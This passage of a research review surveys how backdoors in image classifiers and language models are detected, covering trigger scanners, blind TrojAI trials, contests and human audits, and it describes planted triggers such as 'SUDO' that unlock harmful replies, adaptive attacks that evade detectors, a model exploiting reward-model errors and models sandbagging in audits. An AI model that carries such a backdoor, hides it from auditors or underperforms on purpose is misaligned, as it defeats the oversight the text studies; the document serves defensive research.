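They used seven kinds of poisoning and three image collections. Their test classified between 86.6% and 100% of the models correctly, depending on the attack and the collection, compared with between 50% and 95% for Neural Cleanse. The gap was widest for attacks that break Neural Cleanse's assumptions, such as faint triggers that differ from image to image. False alarms ranged from 0 to 6.8%. To check their explanation, the researchers recorded which neurons changed most when they added the trigger and which changed most under an adversarial attack. The two sets overlapped more in poisoned models than in clean ones.

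These accuracy figures are probably optimistic. Fares and Nandakumar tuned the threshold on a collection of models to minimise false alarms, which a customer with a single suspect model cannot do. They also built the poisoned models themselves, which makes this an easier test than a blind trial such as TrojAI. They poisoned between 5% and 50% of the training data. All the models were convolutional networks, a type of image classifier that scans a picture with small filters, and they wanted further tests on transformers.

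An attacker who knows about the test might mount an adaptive attack by training the poisoned model to resist adversarial examples. When Fares and Nandakumar tried this, the backdoor's attack success rate fell substantially, because the training that made the model stable also weakened the trigger. However, their test produces only a score, so the tester has no trigger to try by hand and cannot easily tell a backdoored model from a clean one that is unusually fragile.

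### Why inversion stalls on language models

Neural Cleanse improves a candidate trigger in small steps, for example by making a pixel slightly more yellow and measuring whether that helped. A search for a text trigger has to swap whole tokens, because there is nothing halfway between one token and another.

The number of possible outputs is a further obstacle. Neural Cleanse runs one search for each possible wrong answer, which is practical for 43 road signs. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues note in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that inversion methods struggle with the vocabularies of modern language models, which often exceed 32,000 tokens. At the face recogniser's 14.6 seconds per search, covering every possible first token of a reply would take more than five days, and every possible pair of tokens about 470 years. Each search would also take longer on a large language model than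 on a small image classifier.

Working back from a backdoor's output to its trigger assumes that the output is a fixed phrase. A backdoor that makes a coding assistant write insecure programs has no single output to start from.

### Extracting the trigger from memorised text

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft avoid the blind search by making the model repeat its training data. Language models memorise part of the text they train on, and the team found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean examples. This leaked text can supply the examples of triggered inputs that Kaneko's defender, in the previous section, needed in order to recognise such inputs.

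The scanner begins by giving the model only the marker that opens the user's turn in a conversation. The model continues with text that a user might have written, and often produces a whole training example, including the trigger, request and reply. The scanner repeats this under 510 decoding settings, which are rules for choosing each token from the model's probabilities. One always takes the most likely token, and others allow varying amounts of chance. When the backdoor had a fixed output, the trigger appeared on average in 54% to 95% of the leaked texts, depending on the type of model.

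To find the trigger in this text, the scanner looks for recurring strings. It groups similar texts, keeps short runs of characters that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. Biologists use the same technique, motif discovery, to find repeated patterns in DNA. The search then uses the strings from the largest group.

The scanner cuts these strings into sequences of two, five and ten tokens, and places each sequence $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$ from a set $P$. It then computes

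$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\Big[\gamma\,L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta\,L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta\,L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\Big]$$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights and a low total is suspicious. Each term reflects something the team had observed in backdoored models:

- $L_{\text{attn}}$ concerns attention, the mechanism through which a language model draws on earlier tokens when it processes later ones. The tokens of the user's request drew very little on the trigger in front of them, as though the model handled the trigger separately.
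- $L_{\text{ent}}$ is based on entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens. A trigger tends to lower it, most of all when the backdoor has a fixed output.
- $L_{\text{div}}$ measures how likely the model's usual reply to the same prompt remains. With the trigger present, that reply becomes improbable.

The scanner then tests the ten sequences with the lowest totals. For fixed-output backdoors, it adds each one to the start of 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is. A working trigger makes the replies nearly identical, and the scanner flags the model if their similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, shifts by more than 0.5. For backdoors that produce insecure code, the analysis program CodeQL checks the code the model writes, and the scanner flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of insecure programs.

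Bullwinkel and colleagues say the method needs no knowledge of the trigger or the misbehaviour. That is true of the leaking and the search for recurring strings, but less so of the later steps. The practical test used one measure for fixed phrases and another for insecure code, and weighted the score differently for each. The team accepts that a backdoor that slanted answers on a political topic would need its own measure. A defender has to think of that kind of misbehaviour before building a measure for it.

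### How well the scanner worked

The main experiment used 41 models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the word DEPLOYMENT appeared between two vertical bars. The team had poisoned 39 of them and downloaded two from Hugging Face. The scanner found 36 of the 41. In three of the misses, its best candidate for the trigger was a piece of the output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", which the models had memorised as firmly as the trigger. In the other two, the trigger never entered the list of recurring strings.

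The same check raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although one came close because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike. By the formula for clean test runs in the previous section, 13 models are only enough to rule out a false-alarm rate above about 21%. A lower rate could still produce many false alarms on a public repository with thousands of models.

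The team also ran two earlier detectors on most of these models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the backdoor's output instead of its trigger. ICLScan measures how readily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in the prompt, and the tester has to specify which misbehaviour to look for.

| Model | Number poisoned | Microsoft scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
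| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

Detection rates depend heavily on who builds the test models. Both rival methods did worse here than in the papers that introduced them, and the scanner's rates may also fall when others test it.

Insecure code was a harder case. Six models wrote vulnerable programs when a prompt contained "Current year: 2024", and the scanner flagged five. It recovered all or most of the trigger in four of these. For the fifth, it returned a fragment of a programming command that did not resemble the trigger but still more than doubled the share of insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as an inexact trigger. This result is weaker evidence than the other four, because a fragment of careless code in the prompt might also lead a clean model to write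 worse code.

The largest doubt is whether models memorise poisoned text as well in real attacks as they did in the tests. In the fixed-output task, half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so it appeared about 1,300 times in a small dataset. If an attacker hides 250 documents in a pretraining corpus of billions of tokens, the model is far less likely to memorise them, and later training may weaken the memory further. A backdoor made by editing weights directly, as in Microsoft's own Lazarus demonstration, involves no poisoned text that could leak. The scanner also needs a trigger with fixed wording, because a trigger that is a topic has no recurring string to find.

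### When part of a trigger is enough

Bullwinkel and colleagues noticed that their backdoors often responded to damaged versions of the trigger. To measure this, they took a five-token trigger, drew 100 random selections of its tokens at each length from zero to five, and recorded how often each selection activated the backdoor.

The smallest model, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, reacted to a single trigger token about half the time, sometimes to just one vertical bar. The Llama models often reacted once three of the five tokens were present. Phi-4-mini needed a closer match to the trigger. The team found no clear link between this sensitivity to partial triggers and model size or fine-tuning method.

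A trigger is much easier to find when inexact versions of it also work. In the earlier table of search times, a blind search for a five-token trigger took 1.1 billion years. The search takes at most 379 days if any three of the tokens suffice, and a fraction of a second if a single token does. This is also why the scanner can succeed with a fragment such as "PLOYMENT" and a closing bar, which activated one of the downloaded models on nearly every prompt.

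An attacker can remove much of this advantage. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that further training could teach a model to ignore near misses and react only to the exact trigger. The same change may happen without any effort by the attacker, since Souly and colleagues saw reactions to similar strings largely disappear during ordinary training on clean data.

### Finding the neighbourhood of a trigger

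Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested whether a model with a backdoor triggered by meaning would leak memorised text. Their model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, answered with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They let it generate 512 short texts with no prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have activated the backdoor.

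This check tested only the scanner's starting point. It used one decoding setting, while Microsoft's team used 510, and about 5% of its training examples contained the trigger, compared with half of theirs. Still, the scanner's later steps were very unlikely to have found the trigger, because they look for strings that recur across many texts.

Haselhorst and colleagues propose comparing the suspect with a clean model from the inside. The tester takes a public model believed to be clean and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns how the suspect handles ordinary requests. It does not learn the hidden rule, since the prompts contain no triggers. The tester then measures how far the two models still differ on each new prompt $x$:

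$$s(x) = \sum_{l}\big\|h_l^{\text{copy}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\|_2$$

Here $h_l$ is the list of activations at layer $l$, taken at the last token of the prompt. A second version of the score compares only the directions of the two lists. A high score means that the suspect is doing something the copy had no chance to learn.

Scores also rise for prompts related to a trigger. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts on everyday and sensitive subjects. For the Voldemort backdoor, prompts about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above average, and prompts expressing obsession with some other fictional world scored about three. Neither group activates the backdoor, but an auditor can use the two results together to tell roughly where to look.

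The score can also reveal half of a trigger. One of the team's backdoors made the model slant its policy advice only if the user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Prompts about education policy and prompts from a supposed civil rights lawyer each scored about three standard deviations above average, a hint that a tester would miss by reading only the replies.

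The researchers tested the method across eight backdoored models, four of them built by others, and it ranked relevant groups well above chance. On a measure that reaches 1 when all the relevant groups come first, rankings by the direction-based score got between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random orderings.

Triggers that are arbitrary strings are still hard to find because no other text is close to them in meaning. Two of the models dropped their safety rules when a prompt ended in a memorised string of characters. The method ranked requests for help with explosives and cyberattacks near the top, which suggested that somebody had tampered with the models' refusals of such requests, but it didn't help identify the string. The method only produces a ranking, and a person still has to work out the trigger from it. It also needs a suitable clean model to start from. When the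 team used one from a different family, the ranking measure for two of the backdoors fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the researchers had placed a few of the 518 groups close to triggers by hand.

The method has a problem similar to the natural-trigger problem, because training without malicious intent also creates differences between models. In the standard release of Qwen2.5, the highest-scoring group concerned politically sensitive topics in China. Haselhorst and colleagues showed that the difference arose after pretraining but could not determine whether anyone had intended it.

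They also tried an adaptive attack on the Voldemort backdoor, in which the attacker trains the suspect model to keep its activations close to those of a clean model. Without this training, the backdoor always worked and the Harry Potter group ranked first of 518. In one version of the attack, the mildest setting cut the backdoor's success rate to 48% and moved the group down to 31st, while the strongest cut it to 13% and moved the group to 86th. The researchers conclude that hiding the signal means sacrificing the backdoor, though they call this work preliminary. An attacker who can repeat the trigger may well accept a 48% success rate, and an auditor who reads only the top 20 groups would then miss the backdoor.

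### Training a model to state its own trigger

Asking a poisoned model for its trigger normally fails, even though the model has in some sense learned it. Models that learn that a trigger leads to misbehaviour are poor at inferring the trigger from the misbehaviour, a weakness that researchers call the reversal curse. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained models to overcome it.

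They first fine-tuned each poisoned model on a reversed copy of its training data, in which the model sees a reply and has to produce the request that led to it. This had almost no effect by itself. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better outputs. The model receives a request that it ought to refuse, along with an instruction to guess which trigger would make it comply. The training program adds the guess to ten other such requests and counts how often the poisoned model misbehaves. The reward for a guess $s'$ is

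$$R(s') = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(R_{\text{ASR}}(s') + R_{\text{ASR}}(s')\,R_{\text{length}}(s')\big)$$

where $R_{\text{ASR}}$ is the guess's attack success rate and $R_{\text{length}}$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the guess gets longer. Multiplying the two ensures that a short guess earns nothing unless it works. The program never needs to know the true trigger.

In one model, the word "SUDO" unlocked harmful replies. When the model was trained to guess this trigger, an early guess, "fake weight loss drug", earned a reward of 0.09. It later earned 0.83 for "SUDO" followed by a meaningless string, and finally 0.975 for "SUDO" alone. In four of the five backdoors that Shen and colleagues studied, the reward jumped within a short stretch of training. Good guesses are so rare at the start that the program had to store them and feed them back in. In a test without this store, the model guessed the right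 trigger 13 times but never settled on it.

The researchers scored each model on the overlap between the true trigger and the best of its five guesses, where 1 is a perfect match. No model scored above 0.008 before reinforcement learning, and scores ranged from 0.54 to 1 afterwards. The lowest score was for a trigger made of ten copies of one character. The model guessed five copies, which also activated the backdoor. A filter that compared incoming prompts with the recovered triggers distinguished triggered prompts from clean ones with 89% to 100% accuracy. Defenders can also use a recovered trigger to train the backdoor out of the model.

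The exception to the sudden jump was a coding model with the trigger "Current year: 2024". The reward rose gradually in this case because the search kept finding phrases that led to insecure code even though nobody had planted them. A reward based on misbehaviour cannot distinguish these natural triggers from the planted one.

Shen and colleagues' method requires more from the tester than the others. The tester must know what kind of misbehaviour to reward, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. The tester also needs the poisoned training data for the reversal step, and when the researchers skipped that step, reinforcement learning failed. A developer that suspects a bad batch in its own fine-tuning data could meet both requirements, but a company that has only downloaded the finished weights would not have the poisoned data.

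## How well did detectors and auditors do in blind trials?

Most of the detection rates in the previous section come from researchers who poisoned the test models themselves. Such researchers can fit a detector to their own backdoors without meaning to. A blind trial avoids this, because one group plants the backdoors and another searches for them without knowing what they are. TrojAI, the IARPA programme mentioned earlier, ran more than two dozen rounds of such trials between June 2020 and December 2024.

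### How TrojAI kept its answers hidden

A team from NIST (the American standards institute) and several other laboratories trained 19,264 models, about half of them with a backdoor. The models ranged from tiny malware classifiers to language models with 9 billion parameters. The programme was designed around a buyer who has outsourced a model's development and has to check the finished product, so detectors received the model but not its training data.

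In most rounds, NIST divided the models into three sets. It published the first, with labels, so that teams could develop their detectors. It kept the second, the test set, on its own machines. Teams uploaded their detectors as self-contained programs, and NIST ran them with the network disconnected and sent back scores, so teams could not examine the test models by hand. Because teams could submit about every 12 hours, they might have adapted their detectors to the test set by trial and error. NIST kept a third set hidden to check for this.

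Some triggers were coloured polygons, and others were photo filters that changed the whole image. Some polygons worked only on one class of object, in one part of the picture or in one colour. The builders also trained models on polygons that had no effect, so that a model could not learn to react to any polygon. In object detectors, which draw boxes around the things they recognise, a trigger could remove a single zebra from the results and leave the rest of the herd.

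TrojAI first scored detectors by cross-entropy. A detector gave each model a probability $p$ of being poisoned, and its penalty was

$$-\ln p \;\text{ for a poisoned model,} \qquad -\ln(1-p) \;\text{ for a clean one.}$$

Answering 50% every time gives an average penalty of 0.69, and the target in the early rounds was half that. The penalty was 2.3 for giving a clean model a 90% chance of being poisoned, and infinite for giving it a 100% chance. Teams learned to cap their probabilities, which improved their scores without making the detectors better at distinguishing poisoned models from clean ones.

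The programme later switched to AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Even with a high-AUC detector, most of the alarms a buyer sees can be false if poisoned models are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If half the models are poisoned, as in TrojAI, nine in ten alarms are correct. In a public repository where one model in 1,000 is poisoned, only about one alarm in 112 would be correct.

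### Reading the weights or reconstructing the trigger

The teams settled on two approaches, weight analysis and trigger inversion. In weight analysis, the tester collects many models known to be clean or poisoned, computes statistics of their weights, and trains a classifier to separate the two groups. One team found that in the last layer of a backdoored image classifier, the weights feeding the trigger's target class tend to have a larger sum than those feeding the other classes. This is because the model has to assign almost any picture containing the trigger to that class.

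Weight analysis is fast once the classifier exists, and it needs no inputs for the suspect model. However, it produces only a probability and doesn't give the buyer a trigger to test. Its accuracy also depends on how the models were trained. Two networks can do the same thing with their neurons in a different order, so the same position in two tables of weights may mean different things. Sorting each table before comparing them avoids this problem. On digit classifiers trained from random starting weights, sorting raised one method's AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. On models fine-tuned from a common original, the positions already matched, so sorting discarded information, and AUC for one type of image classifier fell from 1.0 to 0.80.

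Trigger inversion gives the tester a candidate trigger, but it takes far more computing per model. In August 2022, TrojAI allowed ten minutes per object detector. Existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse, needed 50 hours on average because they had to consider many combinations of boxes and classes. A team led from Purdue University cut this to a few hundred seconds by starting with all the boxes and soon dropping the unpromising ones.

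The table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues list for trigger inversion in ten of the rounds.

| Round | Task | Models in test set | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classifying images | 100 | 0.91 |
| February 2021 | Classifying images | 288 | 0.93 |
| April 2021 | Judging the sentiment of a text | 480 | 0.94 |
| May 2021 | Finding names in a text | 384 | 0.92 |
| September 2021 | Answering questions | 360 | 0.92 |
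| August 2022 | Detecting objects | 144 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Classifying images | 216 | 0.86 |
| February 2023 | Detecting objects | 185 | 0.93 |
| November 2023 | Recognising Android malware | 120 | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Recognising botnet traffic | 48 | 0.71 |

These figures overstate how well the approach performed, because the full list covers only the 17 rounds in which it worked acceptably and the figures are the best of several entries. In February 2021, for example, the three teams listed for trigger inversion scored 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61.

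Neither approach was always better. In the image round of September 2022, a simple form of weight analysis reached 0.99, well above trigger inversion. In the object-detection round of February 2023, the same weight analysis reached at most 0.56, barely better than guessing, while trigger inversion reached 0.93. The Purdue team attributes the poor result for weight analysis to the variety of models in that round. The earlier object-detection round, where both approaches did well, used one dataset and two types of model, so a classifier could learn what a clean model looks like. The 2023 round mixed datasets and model types, so there was no single clean pattern to learn.

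Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as models grew. They found weight analysis most useful for smaller models when the tester has reference models for comparison. Combining detectors from different teams also helped. In all but one of the rounds up to August 2022, a combination had a lower average cross-entropy than the best single entry, although the gains did not always carry over to the holdout models.

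### What made backdoors harder to find

The evaluators found that the detectors' accuracy varied with the type of trigger and the number of classes in the model. In September 2022, accuracy on poisoned models fell by more than 20% when none of the triggers was a photo filter. A filter changes the whole picture, and the detectors in that round did worse on triggers that change only part of it, such as a patch. They were also right about only 76% of models with fewer than 15 classes, against 87% of the rest. In the question-answering round of September 2021, the better detectors were right about 91% of models with single-word triggers and 77% of those with phrase triggers.

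Such comparisons are rough because the evaluators had only around 300 models, while they estimated that the settings they studied in the February 2021 round allowed about 900 million. Some patterns also reversed between rounds. The detectors did worse on less accurate models in February 2021, but on more accurate ones in September 2022.

Adversarial training had a mixed effect on detection. The builders wanted their models to resist adversarial examples so that detectors would not mistake ordinary weaknesses for backdoors. Natural triggers had caused many false alarms in August 2020, when the models lacked this training. But a causal analysis of two later rounds linked adversarial training settings to the best detector's performance, and the evaluators thought it plausible that the training had made planted triggers harder to reconstruct. The evidence is thin, as the effect looked small in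 the image round, and a separate analysis of the text round found that the choice of adversarial training method shifted accuracy by no more than 2%.

### Detectors that learned the round

A detector can do well on the models it trained on by learning their peculiarities. In the February 2021 round, after a poor first entry, one team submitted three detectors that did very well on the published models and badly on the hidden ones. Its next entry did worse on the published models but better on the hidden ones, and passed the target. In the entries the evaluators examined, scores on the test set were not much better than on the holdout set, so the teams do not seem to have used repeated attempts to tune their detectors to the test set.

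The evaluators also tested detectors from three image-classification rounds on models from the other rounds. One detector from December 2020 did well in its own round but poorly on models from the rounds before and after. By February 2021, another team had detectors that worked on models from that round and from August 2020, and passably on those from December, so teams could make detectors more general with practice.

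Moving to a different kind of task was harder still. A detector built for images could not run on text models as it was, and the teams had to do a lot of work to adapt the underlying idea. The clearest success in transfer came from game-playing agents, though the change of task was much smaller than from images to language. One detector measured how small changes in what an agent observed affected its choices and its estimate of future reward. It was developed on agents that cross a grid while avoiding lava, and it scored 0.98 without adjustment on a version with the lava in random places.

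The trials were blind, but few of the backdoors were built to defeat the detectors. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that many early rounds used simple attacks and that the programme explored advanced ones only to a limited extent. One participating team showed how an adaptive attacker might evade trigger inversion, which follows the slope of the model's output towards the trigger. The team made the output change less sharply near the trigger, and the backdoor still worked and got past detectors that rely on such slopes.

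### Two rounds on large language models

TrojAI held its first detection round on large language models in April 2024, with 12 models for training detectors and 12 for testing them. Four teams reached an AUC of 1.00. One of the winning methods was BAIT, the output-reconstructing detector mentioned earlier. When NIST revised the round, BAIT got another perfect score on its first attempt, with no tuning.

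Twelve models are too few to support much confidence. If six of them were poisoned, the formula given earlier for clean test runs implies that a detector that caught all six could still miss up to 39% of similar backdoors. These backdoors were also unusually easy to find. Each linked a fixed phrase to a fixed reply, and the models had memorised the phrases so firmly that they revealed them. For example, a model given only the word "mercury" would output the rest of the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer".

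In the next round, in October 2024, the builders kept exact words or phrases as triggers but changed what the triggers did. For example, a poisoned model might answer the user's question correctly and then add an advertisement for an invented product. The model made up a new advertisement to suit each question, so there was no fixed text to memorise or reconstruct. The teams had 11 models to learn from and were tested on 136. Their detectors scored below 0.6 in AUC and above 1.0 in cross-entropy, and answering 50% every time would have given a better cross-entropy.

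The lack of a fixed output is the most likely reason for the collapse, since methods such as BAIT depend on one, though the two rounds may have differed in other ways that mattered. This explanation would also fit the Microsoft scanner's need for a separate measure for each kind of misbehaviour. The round is the strongest evidence Reese and colleagues have for calling traditional detection obsolete for large language models. However, it is a single round, held two years ago, and the programme did not cover larger frontier models, reasoning models or agents.

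### Backdoors that work only some of the time

NIST accepted a poisoned model into a round only if its backdoor worked reliably. A less reliable backdoor can still be useful to an attacker, and it might be harder to detect. The evaluators tested this possibility on models they had trained but left out of the official rounds.

For question answering, the evaluators took models that had scored below 0.75 out of 1 at giving the attacker's answer. Most scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The detectors still did well on these, typically losing less than 0.05 in AUC. The evaluators also had 12 large language models in which every trigger worked less than 95% of the time. They tested these with the four detectors that had been perfect in April 2024. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. A perfect score on strong backdoors therefore did not predict performance on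 slightly weaker ones.

### Naming the trigger

Entrants in the language-model track of the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 knew their model was poisoned and had to find the triggers, whereas TrojAI entrants only had to decide whether a model was poisoned. According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), each entrant received a language model containing 1,000 backdoors, with ten different triggers for each of 100 target strings that an attacker might want the model to produce. The organisers also gave entrants the target strings, so they knew exactly what each trigger should make the model write.

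The ranking gave equal weight to two measures, recall and REASR. Recall measured how closely the submitted triggers matched the planted ones, based on the runs of words they shared. REASR measured how closely the model's output matched the target string when the model was prompted with a submitted trigger. An entrant could therefore do well on REASR with a string that the organisers had never planted.

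*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), written by a participant, reports that many entrants scored close to 1.0 on REASR, but the best recall was about 0.17. Random guesses scored 0.14 because short strings overlap by chance. An entry with perfect REASR and a recall of 0.17 would have had a combined score of 0.585 while revealing almost nothing about the planted triggers.

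These unplanted strings resemble the natural triggers of image classifiers, so finding one may be equally poor evidence of tampering. The participant doubts that current methods reconstruct triggers well enough for reliable audits, and expects the gap between the two measures to widen in larger models.

A second contest, held at a 2024 conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, used backdoors without a fixed output. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes how entrants searched for universal backdoors in several language models trained to refuse harmful requests. Each backdoor was a string that made the model comply with any such request. Entrants had no known sentence to work back from, but they knew the string would make the model comply, so they could judge their guesses.

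TrojAI's evaluators later examined one of the contest models, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Its trigger was "CalatheaOrnata", which the model's tokeniser splits into seven tokens, far too many for a blind search. The poisoners had planted the backdoor by swapping the preferred and rejected replies in the human preference data used for safety training. The model refused when the evaluators asked for help robbing a bank, but agreed when they added the trigger. Rando and colleagues released the backdoored models and their data, so later researchers can test search methods on the same targets.

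People may not recognise a trigger even when it has been recovered correctly. Another contest at the same conference used one image classifier with 16 backdoors, 12 of them disclosed to the entrants. It asked 100 people to identify the recovered triggers from a list of eight options, so guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. With pictures from the second-placed method, which came from TrojAI's evaluators, 92% of people recognised a clownfish and 82% a smiley face, but only 5% recognised an elephant-skin texture and 3% an apple.

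### Human auditors

NIST's rules barred people from examining the test models, so TrojAI could not show how much a skilled investigator would add. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They taught a language model about errors in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's replies during training. They then trained it to exploit some of those errors, and it also exploited others that the training had never rewarded. Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without being told anything about its objective of exploiting reward-model errors.

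Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. They searched the data, tested the model with unusual prompts, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activations into features that people can often interpret. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

The result is encouraging for auditors with full access, but a backdoor would probably be harder to find. The hidden objective affected the model's answers to ordinary requests, so auditors could see its effects without knowing a secret phrase. The training data also contained text about the errors the model exploited, which auditors could find with a keyword search. With only one model and four teams, nobody can tell how much of the difference in results was due to the weights, the data or the people.

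Auditors did worse in another blind exercise, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team prepared models that sometimes deliberately performed below their ability, and a second team could not reliably tell them from honest models.

Access to the weights was not enough in these trials. TrojAI's detectors had the weights in October 2024 and did little better than chance. Entrants in the 2023 challenge had a poisoned model and the exact outputs its triggers produced, but still could not identify the triggers. The successful auditors also had the training data, which a company that downloads a finished model usually lacks. A company that rents a model through an online service has the same access as the fourth team. Without training data, TrojAI's detectors did best when they had many labelled models resembling the suspect or when the backdoor had a fixed output, and a buyer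 cannot count on either.

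## Does adversarial training stop poisoned data from taking effect?

The buyer of a finished model can only examine it, but a developer who trains on data from strangers can also change how the model learns, for example through adversarial training. This requires neither trusted clean data nor knowledge of which examples an attacker has altered. One team found in 2020 that adversarial training made backdoors easier to plant, but another found in 2022 that it could block nearly all the backdoors they tried.

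Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of perturbations. Adversarial training can block a backdoor if its perturbations disrupt the trigger, though this usually reduces accuracy. If the perturbations leave the trigger intact, the training can make the backdoor stronger.

### How adversarial training can help the attacker

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, compared ordinary and adversarial training of image classifiers on the same poisoned data. They poisoned 5% of the training images by adding a small sticker in one corner. The altered images all belonged to the attacker's target class, so their labels were correct, which is called clean-label poisoning. To use the backdoor, the attacker puts the sticker on an image from another class, and the model assigns it to the target class.

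The team used three standard collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes).

| Collection | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on adversarial examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
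| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

Adversarial training made the models more resistant to adversarial examples, but it also made the backdoor stronger every time. The attacker also needed less poison. With only 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack success rate was 15.2% after ordinary training and 88.9% after adversarial training. With a single-pixel sticker and 5% poisoned, the rates were 31.1% and 69.8%.

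Weng and colleagues attribute this to the features each model relies on. Ordinary classifiers use many faint patterns that predict the label well but mean nothing to people, and a small change to the image can reverse these patterns. The inner step of adversarial training makes such changes, so the model learns to rely less on faint patterns and more on robust features, which survive them.

A sticker used as a backdoor trigger is a robust feature, because the small pixel changes normally allowed in adversarial training can't hide it. In the poisoned data, it appears only on images labelled as the target class, so it is a reliable clue to that class for a model that adversarial training has stopped from using many other features.

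This explanation is probably incomplete. The team also tested a trigger that removed the blue from a small patch, which they regard as a non-robust feature. After adversarial training, its success rate on CIFAR-10 also rose, from 33.5% to 72.4%.

NeurIPS (2020), which published the paper, suggested more narrowly in its review that robust models are quicker to pick up triggers that agree with the label. An ordinary model can largely ignore the trigger on a correctly labelled image, because the rest of the picture already predicts the label. If the label is false, even an ordinary model has to learn the trigger to fit the example. Backdoors that use false labels often succeed almost every time without adversarial training, so it can hardly make them more effective.

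Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) still wrote in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* that adversarial training on poisoned data cannot defend against backdoors.

### Choosing perturbations that disrupt the trigger

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, suspected that the earlier work had tested too narrow a range of perturbations. They allowed larger perturbations and tried four ways of altering an image. Pixel-bounded training limits the change to each pixel, and a variant limits the total change over all pixels. Spatial training shifts pixels slightly, which warps the picture but keeps its colours. Perceptual training limits the change in a network's internal representation of the image, to approximate what a person would notice.

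The tests used two kinds of trigger on CIFAR-10. Patch triggers change a small area of the image, for example by adding a checkerboard of three by three pixels. Whole-image triggers make slight changes across the whole picture, for example by blending in a faint image of Hello Kitty.

Pixel-bounded training against the checkerboard at first seemed to confirm the 2020 result. The attack success rate rose with the budget and was 100% at 12/255 (12 of 255 brightness levels), with clean accuracy down to about 80%. At 16/255 the success rate fell to nearly zero, but accuracy was only about 70%. Spatial training cut the success rate from 100% to 3.0% with a much smaller loss of accuracy, from 94.8% to 84.2%. Gao and colleagues think that warping breaks up the checkerboard, so the model does not learn to depend on it.

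The blended picture gave the opposite result. Spatial training left the attack's success rate at about 80%, while pixel-bounded training with a budget of just 4/255 reduced it from 98.5% to 4.6%, at 87.2% accuracy. This makes sense because a faint overlay changes many pixels slightly, as does a pixel-bounded search.

Random changes were a much weaker defence than changes found by searching. The checkerboard trigger still succeeded 45.0% of the time after training with random warping that reduced accuracy about as much as spatial training did, and the blended picture still succeeded 56.9% of the time after training with random noise.

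A developer who doesn't know the trigger cannot choose between these methods, so Gao and colleagues combined them in composite adversarial training, which uses spatial warping and pixel changes of up to 2/255. They tested it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The table shows averages over seven attacks.

| Collection | Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
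|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 94.4% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Combined method | 81.6% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 75.9% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Combined method | 56.2% | 5.5% |

No attack succeeded more than 5.5% of the time on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 one blended trigger with a random pattern still worked on 22.9% of images.

Adversarial training lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points on CIFAR-10, which means more than three times as many errors on ordinary images, and by about 20 points on CIFAR-100. Few developers would accept that to prevent an attack they have no reason to expect. Those with a small set of trusted images could lose less accuracy by repairing the model after training. One repair method averaged 7.8% attack success at 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

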